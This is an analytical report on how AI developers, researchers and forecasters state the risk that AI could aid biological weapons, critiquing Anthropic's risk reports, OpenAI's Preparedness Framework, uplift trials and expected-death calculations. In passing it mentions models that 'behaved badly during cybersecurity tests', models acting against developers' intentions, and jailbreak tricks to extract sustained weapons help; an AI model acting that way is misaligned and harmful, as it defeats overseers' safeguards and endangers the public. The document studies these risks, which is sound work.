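# Probabilities and Possibilities in Published Arguments about AI and Biological Weapons

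## Possibility, probability and expected harm

Companies that build large AI models, research institutes, governments and forecasters publish arguments that AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, such as a deliberate epidemic. They worry that a chatbot with an expert's knowledge of biology could give people with little training some of the help that once required a specialist. Some estimate how likely such a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill, while others describe only what a model can do or might make possible.

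*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of "High" biological capability, which a model meets if it gives "novice" actors meaningful assistance "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert in its survey put the "baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic" (one with more than 100,000 deaths) at 0.3% a year.

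OpenAI's definition can be used to design a test or to decide which models need stronger protection. It can't be used to judge whether the danger is larger than that of a natural pandemic, because it doesn't include how many novices would try or how often they would succeed. The 0.3% annual estimate allows that comparison, though it doesn't show what a particular model does. It implies at least 300 expected deaths a year and, if the risk stays constant, a probability of about 3% over ten years.

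Most claims of either kind appear in a few types of document. A developer writes a system card to accompany a new model, describing the misuse it considered, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and also publishes periodic risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, these reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall risk and the company's own contribution to it. For a forecasting panel, outside researchers ask many people for probabilities and publish the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for one such panel, along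 with 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

### Scenario, probability and consequence

The standard definition of risk comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

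R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, about the time horizon. A 0.3% chance per year is a very different risk from a 0.3% chance per century.

Kaplan and Garrick call a list of scenarios and damages without probabilities a hazard. In their example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on a liner is a small one, though the hazard is the same. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes a model's biological capabilities as a hazard, since the same abilities serve medical research and may never lead to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, similarly criticize safety frameworks because their thresholds measure what models can do, which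 is only the source of the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% for stating a risk tolerance as severity and probability, because its thresholds came with no probabilities.

Naming scenarios is still useful. *Dark Speculation* (2025) says that rigorous risk science has to begin by identifying possibilities. Estimating their probability and the size of the losses comes after.

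Anterola and colleagues describe the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks as "effectively zero in the modern era", so there is no past frequency to estimate their probability from. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a lottery. Someone who puts the probability of an epidemic at 0.3% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing one of three marked coupons from a basket of a thousand. An estimator who is unsure of the figure can add a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Whether such numbers are worth publishing is disputed.

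### Six kinds of claim

Claims about AI and biological weapons fall on a scale of six steps, ordered by how much the author commits to.

| Step | Kind of claim | What the author asserts | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possibility claim | Something could happen | Any idea of how likely it is |
| 2 | Capability claim | A model can do a task, or help a person do it, usually on the evidence of a test | Whether anyone would use the ability, and whether it works outside the test |
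| 3 | Verbal rating | The likelihood or risk is "low", "very low" or similar | The number behind the word |
| 4 | Relative or conditional change | The risk rises by some factor, or rises if a stated condition holds | The starting level, or whether the condition holds |
| 5 | Absolute probability | The event has a stated chance in a stated period | The size of the harm |
| 6 | Expected deaths or damage | Each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, then summed | How the total divides between rare disasters and commoner small ones |

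The same wording can express different kinds of claim, as OpenAI's definition shows. Saying that a model meets the definition is a capability claim if the model has passed a suitable test. But OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while acknowledging, in words that Anterola and colleagues quote, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. This is rule-out reasoning, in which a developer adds safeguards because its tests no longer show that a dangerous capability is absent. OpenAI therefore asserted only the possibility that GPT-5 had reached the High level.

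Qualitative risk assessment normally produces verbal ratings. In a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell describes its results as adjectives or comparisons, such as a "small" risk or one bigger than another. To take an example from outside biology, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". These ratings show that the assessed risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

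A conditional probability is the probability of an event if some stated condition holds, but readers can mistake it for an absolute one. For instance, the expert panel's median of 1.5% a year applies if AI matches a top team of virologists on a particular test. To use that figure as a forecast about the actual world, a reader must also judge whether AI has done so.

Severity needs its own score because an author may give a number for deaths but describe likelihood only in words, or the reverse. "An engineered pandemic could kill ten million people" includes a death toll but presents it only as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% figure is a precise likelihood, but it is paired with only a minimum severity. The word "catastrophic" is an imprecise measure of severity because its definitions differ widely. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies it to risks of death or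 serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, while Chin's definition gives several million deaths as an example.

Each step from possibility to probability to expected harm adds a premise, so a careful test of what a model can do may deserve more trust than a death toll based on guesses.

### From "could help" to a number of deaths

Suppose a developer states that its new model could help someone start an epidemic. That is a possibility claim, and it would be true of almost any model with some knowledge of biology.

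The developer then runs a test in which 10% of participants with basic training complete a set of difficult tasks using the internet alone, and 30% do so with the model as well. This is a capability claim, and it assumes that the tasks resemble the real ones. If the developer then calls the risk "low", it has also made an unstated judgement about how many people would attempt the real tasks.

The statement "The model makes an epidemic three times as likely" goes beyond the test result. It assumes that the test's ratio of 30% to 10% also holds for real attempts, and that the model changes nothing else, including the number of people who try. Estimating an absolute probability requires figures for all of these.

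| Premise (all figures invented) | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough training | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of them who try in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that a success spreads into an epidemic | 10% | 10% |
| **Annual probability of an epidemic** | **0.01%** | **0.03%** |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
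| **Expected deaths per year** | **100** | **300** |

The first two rows give one attempt every ten years. Multiplying by the chances of success and of spread gives the annual probability, and multiplying again by the average number of deaths gives expected deaths. An error in any row changes the result by the same factor. If one trained person in a million tried each year, instead of one in ten million, the 300 expected deaths would become 3,000, even with the same model and test.

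Anterola and colleagues write the same calculation as a formula. For each route to an attack, expected harm is the number of attempts a year (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm per success (h):

E[H] = N × P × h

The harm AI adds is this quantity with AI minus what it would be without AI, summed over all routes. They assign values to the terms for cyberattacks. For biology, they consider the evidence too limited to assign values to the number of attempts or the harm, so they give no casualty figure.

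*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) estimated expected deaths in a biological example, using data from an OpenAI study. OpenAI had given 100 participants five written tasks covering the stages of a biological attack. Half had only the internet, half also had a chatbot, and experts scored the accuracy of their answers. Walsh treated the scores as chances of success at each stage, multiplied them together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that a completed attack would kill 100,000 people. The result was 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, although OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

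Much of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities. Raising the average chance per stage from about 35% to about 44% more than triples the product of five stages. Walsh presents the scenarios as theoretical and notes that planning an attack is different from executing one. The totals don't include an estimate of how many people would try, so they measure deaths per attempt rather than per year.

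GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is at the top of the scale because it gives a figure for every term in the expected-harm calculation. Under stated assumptions about what AI enables, it estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

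A 0.03% chance of a million deaths and a 30% chance of a thousand deaths both come to 300 expected deaths, but few people would regard them as the same risk. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability *times* consequence. They prefer "probability and consequence", which includes the full range of outcomes.

### Baseline, uplift and safeguards

The left-hand column of the invented table shows the baseline risk, which is the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other tools, usually the internet. In the example, uplift is the rise from 10% to 30% on the test.

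Improving attackers' skill is only one way a model can add risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and also counts the ability to reach more valuable and better defended targets. If the invented model doubled the number of attempts and tripled their chance of success, expected deaths would reach 600 a year, but a test of skill would not detect the increase in attempts.

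How much harm a relative increase in risk implies depends on the baseline. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and AI makes it five times as likely, AI adds 0.4 expected deaths a year when the baseline probability is one in a million a year, 400 when it is one in a thousand, and 40,000 when it is one in ten. The panel's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is also a fivefold increase, but because both figures are stated, a reader can work out that the absolute increase is 1.2 percentage points. Walsh points out that risk managers can hardly judge whether an increase is acceptable if they know only that AI raises the risk.

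Authors are understandably tempted to report only the ratio when the baseline is mostly guesswork. Kaplan and Garrick recall that engineers likewise used "relative risk" to compare designs when they had little confidence in the figure for either one.

Absolute risk is the level of risk itself, such as 300 expected deaths a year. Marginal risk is what one developer's models add to the risk that already exists, including the risk from other developers' models. If a rival already offers everyone an equally capable model, the marginal risk of releasing the invented model is close to zero. The risk is still 200 expected deaths a year higher than in a world without AI, but the second developer to release can truthfully leave those deaths out of its marginal estimate. Anthropic says it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy because risk depends on other companies in this way. The earlier version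 committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

If safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and checks on users removed 90% of the risk added by the hypothetical model, the extra 200 expected deaths would fall to 20 and the total to 120. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of safeguards with a multiplier on the harm that AI adds. They set it at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers. It is lower when access is restricted and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

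A developer can therefore report, without contradiction, that a model gives novices substantial help and that the risk from releasing it is low, if the help was measured with safeguards off and the risk rating assumes they are on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both conditions in two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research must apply for Mythos. A claim about what the underlying model can do applies to both products, but an estimate of risk has to specify the product and who can use it.

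## Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse without having shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The company calls these safeguards ASL-3 protections, after its scale of AI Safety Levels. They include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, had the lighter ASL-2 protections.

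Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision". Based on its tests, it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic science education who tried to develop such weapons. This is rule-out reasoning, so Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4 might give such help.

The main evidence came from a trial reported in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but no Claude model, while others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3 protections was 2.8 times.

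Opus 4's result was therefore below the threshold, but too uncertain to show whether the model's true uplift was also below it. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the margin of 13 points either way that Anthropic gives for the Opus 4 result.

All the participants also made critical errors. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still fail, so the trial doesn't show that Opus 4 makes an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

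Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose level of protection is in doubt, and gives ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. Automated tests are enough for that comparison. On a virology test with images, for instance, Opus 4.6 scored 48% against a human expert baseline of 22%. The policy makes sense for choosing safeguards, but the best evidence of how much people gain from Claude therefore comes from an older, less capable model.

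The company has also described its early evidence in firmer terms. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic said its evaluations from the previous year showed that older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. That statement may refer to models before Opus 4, or to help for trained researchers rather than beginners. If it covers Opus 4 and beginners, Anthropic is describing a failure to rule out meaningful help as a finding that there was none.

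### Known weapons in the February 2026 report

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 also concerns better-resourced groups. In February, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" CB-1, though with high uncertainty, and that they did not meet CB-2.

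The report's severity figures for known weapons come mostly from COVID-19. Its footnotes cite a United Nations forecast of nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021, a later International Monetary Fund figure of $13.8 trillion, and an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. They also mention the 1918 influenza and the Black Death. These figures show how much damage a natural pandemic can do. Applying them to an attack requires a further assumption about how closely it would resemble a natural pandemic, and Anthropic leaves open how much of the damage to attribute to AI.

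Anthropic gives no such figures for likelihood. It notes that terrorist attacks with these weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. It then writes that AI "could materially increase the likelihood of such events", citing GovAI's study of lone attackers. Anthropic doesn't repeat any of the study's probabilities, so readers don't learn how large an increase it means by "materially".

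This matters because Anthropic argues that a biological attack would be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are relatively rare. Suppose an attack would kill ten million people, in line with the COVID-19 estimate. If AI raises the annual chance of such an attack by one in 10,000, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but if it raises the chance by one in ten million, it adds one. Anthropic's argument holds in the first case and looks weak in the second, and "materially" can describe either increase.

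Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) provides later evidence about attempts. It lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, according to The New York Times, a military institution was doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Anthropic did not know whether the work was meant for weapons. The company chose cases that were notable or novel, so they make it more credible that attempts occur but do not show how often.

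In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" with its models' safeguards in place. It wrote that without those safeguards, people using well-known tricks to get sustained help from a model would be "a very significant threat". Most of the difference between the two descriptions therefore depends on the safeguards. Anthropic also quotes a rare estimate of frequency from an earlier analysis, that highly effective and publicly known ways around the filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It gave no comparable figure for how often anyone would try to exploit them.

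Anthropic gives the same rating, "very low", to marginal risk and to what it calls absolute risk, meaning the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The estimate of absolute risk therefore depends on a demanding condition. If a competitor offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, the actual risk from AI could be well above "very low" without contradicting the report.

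### Novel weapons and a chain of unlikely steps

The February report is more explicit about the likelihood of a catastrophe from novel weapons. Such a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to try to develop a new weapon in violation of international agreements, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

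The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Several uncertain steps are less likely to all happen than any one of them alone, but how much less likely depends on what probability "plausible" means. If each of the three steps has a 5% chance, the whole sequence has a one in 8,000 chance. If each has a 30% chance, the sequence has about a one in 37 chance, more than 200 times as high. The passage also gives no time period.

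Each number in such a product has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A government that has secretly spent years developing a weapon is probably more likely to release one, even by accident, than governments in general. Estimating the last step from the behaviour of all governments would therefore underestimate the probability of the whole sequence.

Anthropic rated this risk "low, but with substantial uncertainty", one step above its rating for known weapons, even though it considers the sequence unlikely. The rating may be higher because Anthropic's strongest safeguards were aimed at known weapons, or because the ratings combine likelihood with severity and a novel weapon could do even more damage. Anthropic does not specify whether "low" describes the probability of a catastrophe or the expected harm, and threats can rank differently on these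 two measures.

The case for "low" relied on the limits of Opus 4.6. In one trial, PhD-level experts who used the model on a difficult virology task averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the capability. Specialists who tested the model over two days found it useful for speed and breadth, but inconsistent at producing new ideas and poor at telling good ones from bad.

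Other results were less reassuring. On questions about creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with a baseline of 0.14 for people with PhDs, though Anthropic calls this a weak signal because it is unclear what score would indicate danger. The company acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, so it was uncertain about what the tests should measure as well as about the results.

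Anthropic did not promise to bring this risk down to "very low". Blocking every use of a model that might contribute to a novel weapon would also block much ordinary research in the life sciences. The company was unsure whether any way of reaching very low risk would do society more good than harm.

### What the ratings mean

Appendix 7.1 of the February report explains how Anthropic chooses which threats to study. The first criterion is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. A footnote relates this to expected damages, which Anthropic sometimes estimates with rough numbers and sometimes judges by informal reasoning. But the appendix doesn't define "very low" or "low", or give a level of expected damage that Anthropic would tolerate.

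The current policy, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard concerns relative change, but the policy does not specify a ratio. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless introduced the risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

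An undefined adjective can determine what Anthropic must publish and who must approve its risk report. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, but wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If this argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

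Anthropic uses "low" and "very low" loosely. The February summary describes the risk from each of its four main threats as "low", but the table before it rates three of them "very low" and adds "but not negligible" for two of those three. In ordinary English a very low risk is also a low one, so the ratings are consistent, but the difference between the two terms became important six months later.

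In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed the August report and found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic chose "low" for misalignment, while thezvi leaned towards "medium". Without a published number from each, readers cannot tell whether the two disagree about the probability of a disaster or use different words for the same probability.

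Disagreement inside the company is one obstacle to publishing numbers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated AI research. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can approve the same word to describe a risk, but outsiders then can't see the disagreement.

### The August 2026 revision

Anthropic issued its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Webull, the company rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about novel ones. It also retroactively changed its February rating for known weapons.

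| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, as first published | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Known weapons, after the August correction | Low | Low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic made the correction because of a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and together they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered the platforms when it wrote the February report.

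The company then searched the transcripts for harmful biological content. After setting aside its own staff's work and deliberate safety tests, it had 62 high-risk conversations left. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

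That second inference is reasonable. An undetected failure lasting eleven months is evidence about how well a company can detect failures, even if nobody exploited this one. On the corrected ratings, the risk from known weapons stayed in the same category between February and August. The reports as published appear to show a rise because Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems changed.

Even if the risk really did rise from "very low" to "low", readers would learn little about the size of the increase. Suppose the boundary between the categories were an annual probability of 0.01%. A rise from 0.009% to 0.011% would cross it, and so would a rise from 0.001% to 0.9%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first rise adds 20 expected deaths a year and the second adds almost 9,000. Readers learn just as little from an unchanged rating, because the risk may have grown many times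 over within the category.

Another difficulty is that a one-word rating combines a best estimate with the confidence behind it, in unknown proportions. In August, Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating to "low", after incidents in which its models behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less sure of those arguments, and people inside the company disagreed about the decision. A probability with a credible interval would show the estimate and the confidence separately, since the interval can widen while the central estimate stays the same.

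The rating for novel weapons stayed low, although the argument behind it must have changed. In February, Anthropic rated the risk low because Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help to well-resourced groups. In the system card for its successors Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company could no longer rely on weak capabilities, so its case had to depend much more on restricting access. It launched Fable 5, the version for the general public, with almost all biology queries blocked, citing a US intelligence assessment that hostile actors exist. Such restrictions can fail in ways that limited capabilities cannot, as the gap on the contractor platforms had shown.

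### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Between the two risk reports, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The earlier wording is in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. Anthropic introduced the new wording in version 3.3 in May.

| Part of the CB-2 threshold | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help to create or obtain and deploy a weapon | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |
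| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Size of the possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version is more precise. It describes a team that can use the model to carry out a whole project that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It also specifies a baseline, so that a model doesn't seem harmless merely because last year's model was almost as good.

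The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that saved an expert team months of work without replacing the specialist the team lacks would meet the old wording but not the new one. The change in the last row makes the threshold easier to reach, because weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 now count. The first change probably matters more in practice, because the obstacle to calling a model dangerous has been doubt about what it can do, much more than doubt about how bad a pandemic would be.

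Anthropic explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". thezvi accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. The blogger also expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which makes committing to thresholds in advance less useful.

The timing lends some support to that worry. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. The February threshold required significant help and potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The card's statement about uplift doesn't mention the scale of harm, so Mythos 5 might not have met the old threshold either. But the revision made it easier to conclude that the model hadn't met the threshold. Anthropic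 called that conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Anthropic's statements about CB-1 became firmer over the same period. In February, it said that Opus 4.6 "potentially" met the threshold. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* summarizes the system card's verdict as "likely crossed". Anthropic then wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is still compatible with doubt. It judged that Mythos 5.1 *has* them, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic had moved from a possibility claim about Opus 4 to a capability claim about its successors. None of these statements includes an estimate of how likely an attack is.

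The card for Mythos 5.1 also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but found the evidence thin. Much of it consists of judgements by a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, which the reviewers estimated gave them two to ten times the model's resources.

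Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, where the conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion. Anthropic had given outside organisations access to a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as the model acting on its own. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished results on chemical and biological weapons could check the expert opinion without making dangerous details public.

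gentic.news reports a more general criticism, that the gap between tests and thresholds creates a bias towards finding a threshold "not crossed". CB-2 describes a complete project, while ethical testing can cover only harmless tasks that resemble parts of it. A model could do well on every such task without demonstrating the whole. If a finding of "crossed" requires that demonstration, it may come too late to be useful. The proposed remedy is a set of intermediate warning levels, which a model could reach on partial evidence.

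In 2025, when Anthropic was similarly uncertain about known weapons, it did the opposite and added protections because it could not rule the capability out. It has handled CB-2 more like that earlier case than its formal finding suggests. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it concluded that the model met only the first. It also kept the biological safeguards from an earlier Fable model when it released Fable 5.1. These precautions answer part of the criticism, since a mistaken "not crossed" does less harm if safeguards are already in place. But they don't make the finding more reliable for governments or other developers who use it to judge how close AI has come to replacing the specialists.

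## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and system cards

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, uses the labels "High" and "Critical" to describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic uses "low" and "very low" to describe risk. OpenAI's labels don't account for the safeguards around a model, so they don't indicate how risky the model is to release.

The labels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI published the second version in April 2025 and was still applying its biology thresholds in September 2026. The first version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because it did not use them in its work.

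The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's law but far lower than the toll of a pandemic like COVID-19. One scenario in GovAI's model of lone attackers would meet it. Severe harm includes both an attack with 5,000 victims and a pandemic with five million deaths.

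### What "plausible" requires

OpenAI tracks a type of capability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests.

| Test | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm |
| Measurable | Capability tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model would produce severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 |
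| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened |

The "plausible" test requires only that a harm be possible, however unlikely it is. A pathway with six steps, each with a one in 100 chance of success, would pass, although an attempt to follow it would have only a one in a trillion chance of success. In ordinary English, "plausible" suggests something more likely than that, so a reader could easily assume that a harm that passes the test has been judged reasonably likely. None of the other four tests requires a particular likelihood either.

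This is a defensible way to decide what to study. Requiring a minimum probability would force OpenAI to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a guess that was too low could end the research that might correct it. In a related footnote, OpenAI argues that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Even so, likelihood seems to have influenced the choice of categories. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list, partly because an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. Those obstacles make success less likely without removing the causal pathway. OpenAI also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, which is relevant to the "measurable" test. In biology, OpenAI has acknowledged that access to laboratories and materials is also a barrier, though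 not an absolute one. Without probabilities, readers can't tell how much harder it thinks the nuclear barrier is to overcome.

### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

For both levels, the framework sets out a capability, the risk that goes with it and what OpenAI must do.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer or make a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
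| Likelihood of harm | "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks | Not stated |
| Severity | No figure | "could cause millions of deaths" |
| What OpenAI must do | Put strong safeguards in place before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

At the High level, OpenAI describes a relative change without giving a ratio or a baseline. At the Critical level, it gives a rough death toll, but only as something that could happen. A reader can't combine the two to estimate expected deaths because they describe different events.

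OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) compared with the tools available in 2021. Like the fixed baseline in Anthropic's revised threshold, this keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. But it also means that the High threshold doesn't measure marginal risk, because a model could reach it even if its users could already download an equally capable one from another company.

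Under the framework, OpenAI considers likelihood only after it has assessed a model's capabilities. It promises to evaluate "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" when people use the model with its safeguards on. For each release that needs safeguards, staff prepare a report that includes the risk remaining after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders.

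The framework gives no probability at which a risk becomes small enough. If safeguards cut the annual chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the expected deaths per year would be five for an attack that would kill 5,000 people and 5,000 for one that would kill five million. Most people would want a much lower probability in the second case, but OpenAI uses the same phrase for both.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The last condition compares two levels of risk, but OpenAI again doesn't specify how large an increase would be meaningful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar language in its definition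 of systemic risk, which includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

### The 2024 trial with GPT-4

OpenAI had tried to connect test results to risk before it wrote these thresholds. In January 2024 it published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 100 people. Walsh later used its data to estimate expected deaths.

Fifty of the participants had PhDs in biology and laboratory experience, and the other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students given it used the ordinary version.

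With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Because the students had the ordinary version, their result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with an unrestricted model.

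OpenAI said it was difficult to turn such results into a calibrated threshold for risk. A better written answer matters only if it changes what someone can do in a laboratory. A gain of 0.88 points might make no difference if an attempt fails whenever one step is badly wrong, but it could make a large difference if the scores work like chances of success that multiply together, as Walsh assumed. The trial could not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

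OpenAI's later documents don't solve this problem. The 2025 framework introduced "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. Most of the thresholds for High are based on the performance of human experts. They give OpenAI a clear rule for when to look more closely or add safeguards, but they don't connect a score to a number of attacks or deaths.

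### From a warning to a precaution

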